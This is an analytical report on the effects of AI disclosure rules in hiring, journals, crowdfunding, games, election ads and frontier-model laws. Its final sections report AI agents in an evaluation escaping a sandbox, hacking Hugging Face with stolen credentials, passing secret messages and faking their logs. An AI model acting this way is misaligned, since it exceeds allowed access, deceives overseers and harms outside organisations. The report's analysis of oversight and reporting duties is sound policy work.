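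In November, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note from another law firm, WilmerHale, advised companies to list their automated hiring tools, but it covered pricing, subscriptions and customer service at least as prominently. The firms' advice suggests that employers now have more reason to expect a compliance check, but it is not evidence that the city has begun to look for employers that disclose nothing.

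### Whether silence is the safer choice

One explanation for the missing audits is that publishing them could expose employers to discrimination claims. The law requires employers to calculate and publish the ratio that a discrimination investigator would look for, and it explicitly preserves applicants' right to sue. Wright and colleagues noted that no federal body had offered a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for employers that publish in good faith. They suggested that lawyers might therefore advise clients to risk the city's fine rather than publish an audit.

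In an example with invented numbers, a tool has an impact ratio of 0.7, and publishing it would raise the chance of a $5 million discrimination case by two percentage points, for an expected cost of $100,000. If the city has a 5% chance of catching an employer that doesn't publish and fines it $547,500, the expected cost of silence is about $27,000. Staying silent is cheaper until the chance of a fine passes about 18%. A designer who hides AI use from a platform faces much the same calculation, but an employer may also be able to avoid the duty lawfully by giving the score less weight.

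Several auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. In the auditors' experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, have a ratio below 0.8 for some group. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios the Cornell team collected were that low. The team also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas. The employer may have stopped using the tool, and it did not reply when the team asked.

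The later collection of audits weakens the argument. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers did publish figures that a lawyer might use against them. Much of the gap between this figure and the Cornell result arises because the Cornell team counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted whole audits. An audit laid out like the city's example has 20 ratios that can fall below 0.8. If each independently had a 2.3% chance of doing so, the rate in the Cornell study, about 38% of audits would contain at least one.

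Those employers may have felt fairly safe, since a low impact ratio is weak evidence against any one company when the audit pools data from many. No one can compare the published audits with those that employers withheld.

Fear of lawsuits probably explains some withheld audits, but it isn't needed to explain most of the missing audits. Even an employer with a fair tool saves money by skipping the audit when the city hardly checks, and 23 of the 26 employers in the survey said the law did not apply. The two explanations can also overlap, since an employer that fears a bad result has a reason to read the scope test narrowly, much as some US federal agencies moved systems out of the category with the most questions.

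The argument also dates from 2024 and assumes that federal officials might act on a published ratio. That threat depends on how interested officials now are in such cases, though applicants can still sue. A city could test the explanation by collecting every audit in confidence and checking whether the unpublished results were worse than the published ones.

### Whether employers changed their tools

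An employer could respond to the law by correcting a biased tool, dropping it, giving its score less weight, or keeping it and describing it differently. The studies provide only limited evidence of which of these responses occurred.

The clearest case of changed conduct is one company in the Cornell survey, which reported that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply with the law. Because this change produced no audit or notice, a student checking the company's website would have recorded the same result as for an employer that ignored the law.

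Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13. The missing audits are hard to interpret because the employers may have dropped their tools, decided that the law did not apply after all, or let the audit lapse. Even where there were two reports, the ratios could not show whether a tool had improved, because some 2024 audits appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before and most gave no version number for the tool. Some employers also replaced the old report with the new one, so later readers could not compare them.

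Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. This disciplining effect is plausible for an employer that has never seen its own selection rates, but their only evidence for it comes from employers that reported dropping their tools.

A newer city law, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders research into how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. To find out whether applicants are better off, researchers would also need selection rates for human recruiters. Local Law 144 requires audits only of software, so an employer that drops a biased tool and returns to human recruiters doesn't have to publish their selection rates.

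## Duties on individuals to disclose generative AI

New York's hiring law applies to organisations, many of which have lawyers who can judge whether a rule covers them. Scientific journals, crowdfunding sites and game shops place similar duties on individuals and small teams that use generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound). These rules cover thousands of deployers, and some took effect on a known date, so researchers can test their impact more directly than that of a city's register.

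Like city departments, writers describe their own AI use and decide whether it is worth reporting, and readers cannot tell whether those who report nothing used no AI. But writers have no colleague to ask awkward questions while they fill in the form, so disclosure is less likely to discipline their use of AI. Writers and artists also have more to lose personally. An official who drafts a register entry for a fraud score seldom gets the blame for the software, whereas an illustrator who admits to using an image generator may lose customers and a reputation for skill. Evidence about individuals is therefore most useful for showing what happens when honest disclosure harms the person disclosing.

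### Journals and the missing statements

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals required authors to declare their use of AI in January 2025. Another 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI writing, and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu also compared journals with and without a policy, using 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. AI-assisted writing grew quickly in both groups from 2023, and the growth rates did not differ significantly.

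He and Bu estimated AI use from the wording of the papers' abstracts. Chatbots use certain words more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 11% of those written by a chatbot. If it appears in 3% of one month's abstracts, the most likely mix is 20% chatbot-written and 80% human-written, because 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3. They used maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the mix that best fits the observed text. Three other detection methods gave similar trends, as did an analysis of 164,579 full papers.

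The method works on groups of papers and cannot establish that a particular author used AI. It may also misclassify formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as chatbot writing. It cannot distinguish papers that a chatbot wrote from papers that a chatbot only polished.

Equal growth does not prove that the policies failed. Nearly all the journals that require disclosure (96.8%) allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, so they were not trying to reduce it. He and Bu also knew which journals had a policy in 2025 but not when each one adopted it. A journal that introduced its rule in December 2024 counts as having a policy throughout, although its authors wrote most of the papers in the sample before then. Papers also take months to reach print. Both problems make the two groups look more alike than they would if the adoption dates were known, and He and Bu accept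 that the policies may not have had time to work. Many authors probably also write a paper before they choose a journal, so its policy comes too late to affect how they write.

Of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI writing assistance in the methods or acknowledgements. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but by then the estimated share of AI content was roughly 17%, about 40 times as high. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of the journals had one, so this is close to what one would expect if the policies made no difference.

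Counts of AI statements in published articles miss some disclosures. Some journals want the statement in a separate section before the references, and a few collect it through the submission system or a cover letter, which readers never see. A review of more than 2,000 medical education articles found AI statements in about 2.5%, according to *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026). That is far below the 81% of researchers who reported using AI somewhere in their work in a 2024 survey. However, many publishers exempt edits that only improve the language, so some authors who declared nothing complied with the rule. This is null compliance again, because an outsider cannot tell which authors had something to declare.

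Authors have reasons other than dishonesty for not disclosing AI use. Ahmetoglu and colleagues list vague guidance, fear of seeming less competent, and poor memory. In one experiment they cite, people who had written with AI often could not say a week later which ideas had been their own. To make disclosure easier, the researchers built a form that asks authors about each use of AI and drafts a statement from the answers. The 31 academics who tried it produced longer and more complete statements than they did unaided, and felt no less comfortable about disclosing. But everyone in the test had already agreed to write a statement, so it could not show whether the form would persuade authors who don't disclose to start doing so.

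### What Kickstarter's rule cost creators

Since 29 August 2023, Kickstarter has required people raising money to state on their project page whether and how they used AI. Ning Wang and Chen Liang's *How to Disclose?* examines 35,832 projects that ended within about a year before or after that date. Creators did not have to declare AI use before the rule, so Wang and Liang identified AI projects by searching titles and descriptions for 132 terms such as "neural network" and "ChatGPT". Projects with a match formed the affected group, and the rest formed the comparison group.

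After the rule, the AI projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than expected from the difference-in-differences comparison. Their chance of reaching the funding goal fell by 5.7 percentage points. The AI projects and the comparison group had followed similar trends in the year before the rule.

The 39.8% figure is an average across many projects that probably carried no AI statement. About 15% of all projects in the sample matched a keyword. If that share also held after the rule, roughly 3,000 projects matched, but only 1,185 disclosed AI use. Some of the others may have hidden their AI use, while others, such as a novel about a robot, may have mentioned AI without using it. When Wang and Liang compared each disclosing project with similar earlier ones, in a sample of 4,880, the estimated fall in money raised was about 63%.

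Factors other than the label may explain part of either figure. Generative tools were spreading quickly, and if newcomers began launching cheap AI projects in late 2023, the average AI project would have raised less even without the label. The comparison adjusts for a creator's past successes and funding goal, but not for the quality of the idea.

A second study, *Will Your AI Turn Backers Away?* (Singhal, Kim and Yoon, 2025), covers more than 63,000 projects launched between 2022 and 2024. It also found that disclosure reduced the chance of success, most of all for technology projects. Because it examines the same rule on the same site, it is a useful check on the first study's calculations but not an independent case.

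Neither study measured whether creators used less AI or hid their use of it. Singhal and colleagues did examine the goals creators set, and found that the penalty came mainly from fewer backers rather than from changed goals. *How to Disclose?* assumes that creators told the truth, because Kickstarter can suspend projects, ban creators who misrepresent their work, and have staff ask for more evidence.

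The evidence on wording is better. Among projects that ended after the rule, those with a vague AI statement raised about 84% less than those with no statement, and those with a specific one raised about 59% less. This difference may arise because more careful creators write more specific statements, so Wang and Liang also ran four online experiments with 318 people in total, changing only the text of a real project's disclosure. On a seven-point scale, willingness to pledge was 4.8 with a specific statement and 3.2 with a vague one. It was 4.6 when the statement described a small role for AI and 1.9 when the statement described a large role for AI. Effusive praise of AI also put people off.

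Creators therefore gain from being specific, which is the rule's aim, but they gain even more from describing AI's part as small. The studies did not track whether creators learned to do this over time.

### Labels on Steam

Valve, which runs Steam, a large online store for PC games, has required developers to disclose generative AI since January 2024. (A game developer who makes art with an image generator is a deployer in the sense used here.) Developers kept using AI under the rule. *Three years of AI on Steam*, by a blogger known as fragwyz, covers 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. About 7% of new games carried an AI disclosure in February 2024, and about a third did by mid-2026. These figures probably understate AI use, because developers report their own use and Valve enforces the rule loosely, as *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) notes.

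Steam games labelled as using AI seem to sell worse. Ross Burton, an analyst at the data firm Game Oracle, studied 9,879 paid games from January to October 2025, using the number of first-month reviews as a proxy for sales. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* reports that labelled games averaged four reviews and unlabelled games seven. After he controlled for publisher, experience and type of game, the gap was about 53%. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports that the gap was larger for established studios and that AI made no difference to low-quality games.

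Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, provides weaker evidence about the label's effect than the Kickstarter studies do. Steam had no AI disclosures before 2024, and Burton compared labelled with unlabelled games from a single year. A player might avoid a labelled game because of the label or because the art looks poor. Burton calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the gap only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and cut reviews by 22%, though a small art budget might do both. Like Wang and Liang, Burton assumed that developers disclose honestly, since Valve controls their income.

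Evidence from players' reviews is inconclusive. In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for words connected with AI criticism, including general insults such as "lazy". The rate was 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The unlabelled group contained only 19 games.

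Steam offers some evidence of late filing. Of the labelled games that earned significant revenue, fragwyz found that 22% had added the label after release, many of them around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its form. The new text made clear that the duty covers content players see or hear, not tools such as code assistants, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. Some of these studios may have been hiding their AI use, while others may have been unsure whether the old rule applied to them or may have added AI content in an update. The clearer rule seems to have prompted filings that the original announcement had not, as in Britain, where departments filed after the government clarified the scope of its standard.

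The wording of disclosures also varies with what is at stake. Among 138 successful AI games, 59% of the statements played down AI's role with words such as "assist", compared with 41% among 400 unsuccessful ones, though successful studios may just write more carefully. Playing down AI can fail when players can see it for themselves. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports that developers who admit to AI audio get no credit for partial honesty when the game's pictures show obvious signs of AI.

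### The trust that disclosers lose

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 people rated creative writing. The experiments changed only what people were told about the writing, which separated the effect of the label from the quality of the work. People rated the writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to. The researchers tried several ways of reducing this penalty, but it persisted.

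In thirteen experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The scenarios included investment funds as well as individuals such as professors, so organisations can evidently lose trust too. Being exposed by somebody else reduced trust even more than disclosing did, a finding that *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* applies to game developers.

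That gives people a reason to disclose only if they expect to be found out. If disclosure lowers readers' trust in a writer by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 40%. That chance has been very low for journal authors, because the method that detects AI use across thousands of papers cannot identify the individual papers that used it. In Wu and colleagues' model of platform labels, creators similarly hide AI use when their audience moderately dislikes it and detection is weak.

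People often conceal their AI use even where no platform checks for it. Nearly half of employees conceal their use of AI tools, according to a 2025 workplace survey cited in FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*. Writers are less likely to acknowledge help from AI than help from a person, and some students change the tone of AI-generated text before handing it in, according to earlier research reviewed in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026).

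Technical marks could raise the chance that undisclosed AI use is exposed. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, though systems already on the market had until 2 December. Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity* (2026) describes Anthropic's response, a hidden statistical pattern in text from its Claude models. The pattern can survive copying and light editing but becomes harder to detect after heavy rewriting. It may also appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only corrected. The mark could therefore expose someone who used AI only for grammar and miss someone who disguised a generated essay.

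How a penalty for AI use changes people's behavior depends on how much time AI saves them and how easily they can hide it. An illustrator who saves little time can go back to drawing. One who saves a lot, and whose work nobody can test for AI, has a reason not to disclose it. An illustrator who cannot hide her AI use faces the penalty however much of the work is her own, so she has less reason to put effort into it.

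### When people expect a label

Researchers led by Ekaterina Jussupow at TU Darmstadt tested the last of these possibilities in two experiments. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* describes the first, in which design students each made two images on the theme of beauty with an image generator. They were to assume that viewers would not know about the AI for the first image but would for the second. Without a label, 12 students tried to make the image realistic and three aimed for something surreal or imaginative. With a label, one aimed for realism and 16 for the imaginative. The number who started from a firm idea of their own fell from nine to three. But every student made the labelled image second, and they spent less time on it on average (3.6 hours instead of 4.7), so practice or boredom may explain some of the change.

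The second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 118 designers, recruited online, to one of four groups. The designers used the image generator DALL-E to make "A Portrait of a Good Life" for a panel of judges. The researchers told them whether the judges had experience of AI image generation and whether the judges would learn that they had used AI.

Designers who expected a panel of laypeople to learn that they had used AI wrote prompts with 31.9% fewer words and reported 13.9% less effort than those who expected it to stay secret. With an expert panel, the differences were small and not statistically significant. The researchers also read the prompts of 101 designers to see whose ideas shaped the image. The table groups the patterns they found.

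| Panel and expected label | Designers | Designer led | Shared | AI led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, no label | 24 | 7 (29%) | 8 (33%) | 9 (38%) |
| Laypeople, label | 23 | 1 (4%) | 10 (43%) | 12 (52%) |
| Experts, no label | 30 | 6 (20%) | 8 (27%) | 16 (53%) |
| Experts, label | 24 | 8 (33%) | 5 (21%) | 11 (46%) |

According to the paper's abstract, most creators who expect a label withdraw and leave the image to the AI. The table only just supports this for a lay panel, in which 12 of 23 designers who expected a label let the AI lead, compared with 9 of 24 who expected no label. The clearer change is that almost none of the designers who expected a label led the work themselves. The groups are small, and the researchers excluded people who pasted in the task and gave no meaningful answers, who may include some of those who withdrew most.

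The researchers attribute this to designers' fear that the audience would not recognise their contribution. Designers who expected a panel of laypeople to see a label did think the panel would credit them with about 44 fewer minutes of work. But they did not expect significantly lower ratings for the image, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. Jussupow et al. asked these questions after the designers had finished, so some designers may have expected less credit because they knew they had done less work.

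Laypeople rated images whose makers expected a label slightly more original, by about 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, but slightly less appealing, by about 0.4 points. They also rated them 0.3 points lower for quality on a ten-point scale. The five expert judges saw no significant difference.

Telling lay judges about the AI also lowered their quality ratings by nearly a point. But the comparison group was falsely told that the designer had used traditional software such as Photoshop. The experiment therefore measured what a designer gains by lying about AI use, and a designer might gain less by saying nothing.

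This effect is harder to generalize to public bodies than the trust penalty is. The designers cared about credit for their own creativity, which a benefits office does not seek. A caseworker who expects every decision to carry an AI notice might also check each one less carefully, but the experiments did not test that. The result for expert panels at least suggests that the audience matters, and many register entries are written for specialists.

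### Election advertising and the missing comparison

When a candidate discloses AI use in a political advertisement, opponents can use that disclosure to attack the candidate. A campaign also risks little by omitting the label, because the authority may not act until after the vote.

Disclosure rules for AI-generated advertisements depend on where the advertisement runs. In the EU, deployers have had to disclose deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video that AI generated or altered) since the AI Act's transparency duties took effect in August 2026. In the United States, campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections faced a labelling rule in some states, a ban in others and no rule in the rest. Florida's law, in force since July 2024, prescribes the wording of the label. It covers only material that shows a real person doing something that never happened, and only if the aim is to injure a candidate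 or deceive voters about a ballot measure, so a campaign can use an AI-generated sunrise or cheering crowd without a label.

A national count of unlabelled AI advertisements is a poor measure of compliance. If researchers found 100, but 60 ran in states without a disclosure rule and 25 ran in states with one but showed only harmless scenery that the rule did not cover, at most 15 broke a rule. The study of AI-written text on candidates' websites had a similar problem.

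States without a disclosure rule are a useful comparison group. If campaigns there label AI content as often as campaigns in states that require it, the duty is probably adding little. If labels are more common where the law requires them, the law has at least increased labelling. To learn whether it also changed how campaigns use AI, researchers would need to count AI advertisements of the kind the law covers, labelled or not, in both groups of states before and after each law took effect.

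## Disclosure rules for frontier models and the record so far

California, New York and the European Union have written disclosure rules for the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are deployers as well as developers, because their own staff test and use new models before the public can. Some of the new requirements cover this internal use.

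*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that those mirroring existing industry practice became law. Any study of the laws' effects therefore has to separate what companies already did from what the laws added.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting operations used in any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties, and all of the fines, apply only to large developers.

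SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law does not set the danger thresholds or the safeguards, but it requires the company to comply with its own framework. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

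The second public document is a transparency report, due no later than the release of each new model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A company can put all of this in the system card, a technical document that many developers already publish with their models.

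Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule they choose, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report for lawmakers with anonymised totals.

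The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while public bodies verify what they say. Verification is the weaker part. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney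 general's suspicions.

One earlier draft of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). That draft would also have made them describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final text requires only a description of how a company "approaches" each subject, so a framework can cover every subject and still be too vague for the company to violate.

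### New York, the European Union and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would revise it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to SB 53, with a few important differences. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The heaviest duties again apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

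One difference is that the New York Department of Financial Services enforces the act and can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department can therefore tighten a vague duty without returning to the legislature. Developers will also have to file disclosures with the state, besides publishing their risk documents and reporting incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. When Hochul first signed the act, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation is three times California's.

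The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose systemic risk.

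The EU's voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report on its risks and safeguards. They publish summaries only where that helps to manage the risk. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

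| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | In force for new models since August 2025 |
| Main reader | The public, with confidential reports to the state | The public and the financial regulator | The AI Office |
| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
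| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The size of the fines differs most. A company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could owe the EU up to €600 million.

No federal law overrides the state laws. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order does not repeal any state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. By October 2026 companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump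 had laid out (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

Illinois has become the third state with a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

### What companies published before the laws

In SB 53's opening findings, lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers had already voluntarily created and published safety frameworks, but complained that reporting was inconsistent. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it did not consider the model a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

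The longest series of measurements is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was 37 in the first edition, in 2023, and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that it fell to 40.

The average score fell partly because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored some companies for the first time. If ten companies average 58 and three new ones scoring 15 each join the list, the average drops to about 48 even if the original ten keep their scores. The researchers still conclude that transparency got worse.

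They also found that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. They attribute this to big companies wanting to avoid a very low ranking but gaining little from a high one. This resembles the unravelling argument without a strong incentive to reach the top. A bad score is embarrassing, but few customers choose a model because its developer documents it well.

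Companies were most willing to disclose the results of capability and risk tests. They disclosed much less about their methods, outside involvement, whether others could reproduce the results, and overlap between training and test data. Overlap can inflate scores because a model may have memorised the answers. If 30 of 100 test questions were in the training data, a model that answers all of those and half of the rest correctly scores 65, compared with 50 if all the questions were unfamiliar.

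SB 53 mainly requires disclosures that companies were already making. Its transparency report must summarize risk assessments and their results, but it does not have to cover reproducibility or overlap. Companies must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting no involvement. An increase in published risk summaries after January 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the law made companies more open.

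The 2025 index appeared in December 2025, so it can serve as a baseline for California's law but not as a test of it. It is a weaker baseline for the EU, where the duties had begun four months earlier.

### The first disputes about compliance

Outsiders can check compliance with the public half of SB 53 more easily than with New York City's hiring law, because the largest developers are well known and a missing framework or report would be noticeable. Null compliance is still possible among developers near the law's computing threshold, because they know how much computing power they used to train a model and outsiders usually have to estimate it. When the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, the law calls for it to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

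It is much harder to see whether a company follows its framework. The first public accusation came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

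The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a very low floor, since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. Because the company writes the plan itself, it can also benefit from ambiguous wording. If a sentence has two readings, the attorney general has to prove that the stricter one applies.

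Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She could read the public documents, but the incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to give the legislature its first anonymised totals until 2027.

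### The attack that nobody had to report

The hearing concerned the most serious test of the law so far. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and it had switched off the filters that normally stop them so that the result would be accurate. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what followed, based on OpenAI's account. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

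Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion several days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part the following week.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

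| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changes to, a model's weights that result in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion, as far as anyone has reported |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

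The fourth is the closest. An independent report found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED says this exclusion covers the evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking. OpenAI has a better argument under the last condition, because a company can reasonably dispute whether one episode "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe. The company also makes that judgement first, as British departments do when they decide whether a tool needs a record.

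The EU's code is stricter on this point because its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is hurt. It is less clear how the code applies to an internal test in the United States that involved an unreleased model and another model.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the earlier hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* predicts that the laws in New York and Illinois will also miss incidents of this severity, and adds that even a reportable incident requires little more than a summary.

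The public therefore learned about the most important incidents of the year from the victim, the press and voluntary statements. If the Office of Emergency Services reports in 2027 that it received no incident reports for 2026, that will not mean there were no incidents, because several companies lost control of their agents that year.

### Investigations and a lawsuit

In February 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office was expanding its expertise through an AI oversight programme (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). By the end of September he had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

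California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance and deceptive business claims are much older than SB 53, so a state without a frontier-model law could bring a similar case.

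The complaint quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and withheld "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, they show how little a company may reveal even when an investigator with legal powers asks for specific documents, and SB 53 requires far less in its summaries.

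None of these accounts reports a fine under SB 53. The law may still have strengthened the investigation, because it makes false statements about catastrophic risk a violation in themselves. But the attorney general opened the investigation after a public disclosure that the law did not require.

### Whether developers changed what they do

The best candidate for a change in conduct is a pause at OpenAI. In August 2026 the company announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work with the model until stronger security controls were in place.

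SB 53 could have contributed to OpenAI's pause. It makes a company's framework binding, including the parts about internal use, so a company that crosses its own threshold and carries on risks a fine and a public accusation. The pause was also a change in conduct, not only in documents. But OpenAI had set capability thresholds before the law existed, and its models had attacked Hugging Face only a few weeks before the pause. It had also paused another unreleased model that escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Fear of a second attack is enough to explain both pauses.

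Other evidence points the opposite way. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

A law that binds companies to their own promises may encourage them to promise less. Suppose a company's framework commits it to stop training when a model passes a test for a dangerous capability. If the company continues anyway, it may face a lawsuit and a penalty of up to $1 million. If it first rewrites the commitment, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Rewriting is easier, much as it was easier for US agencies to move a system out of the top category than to answer the questions about it.

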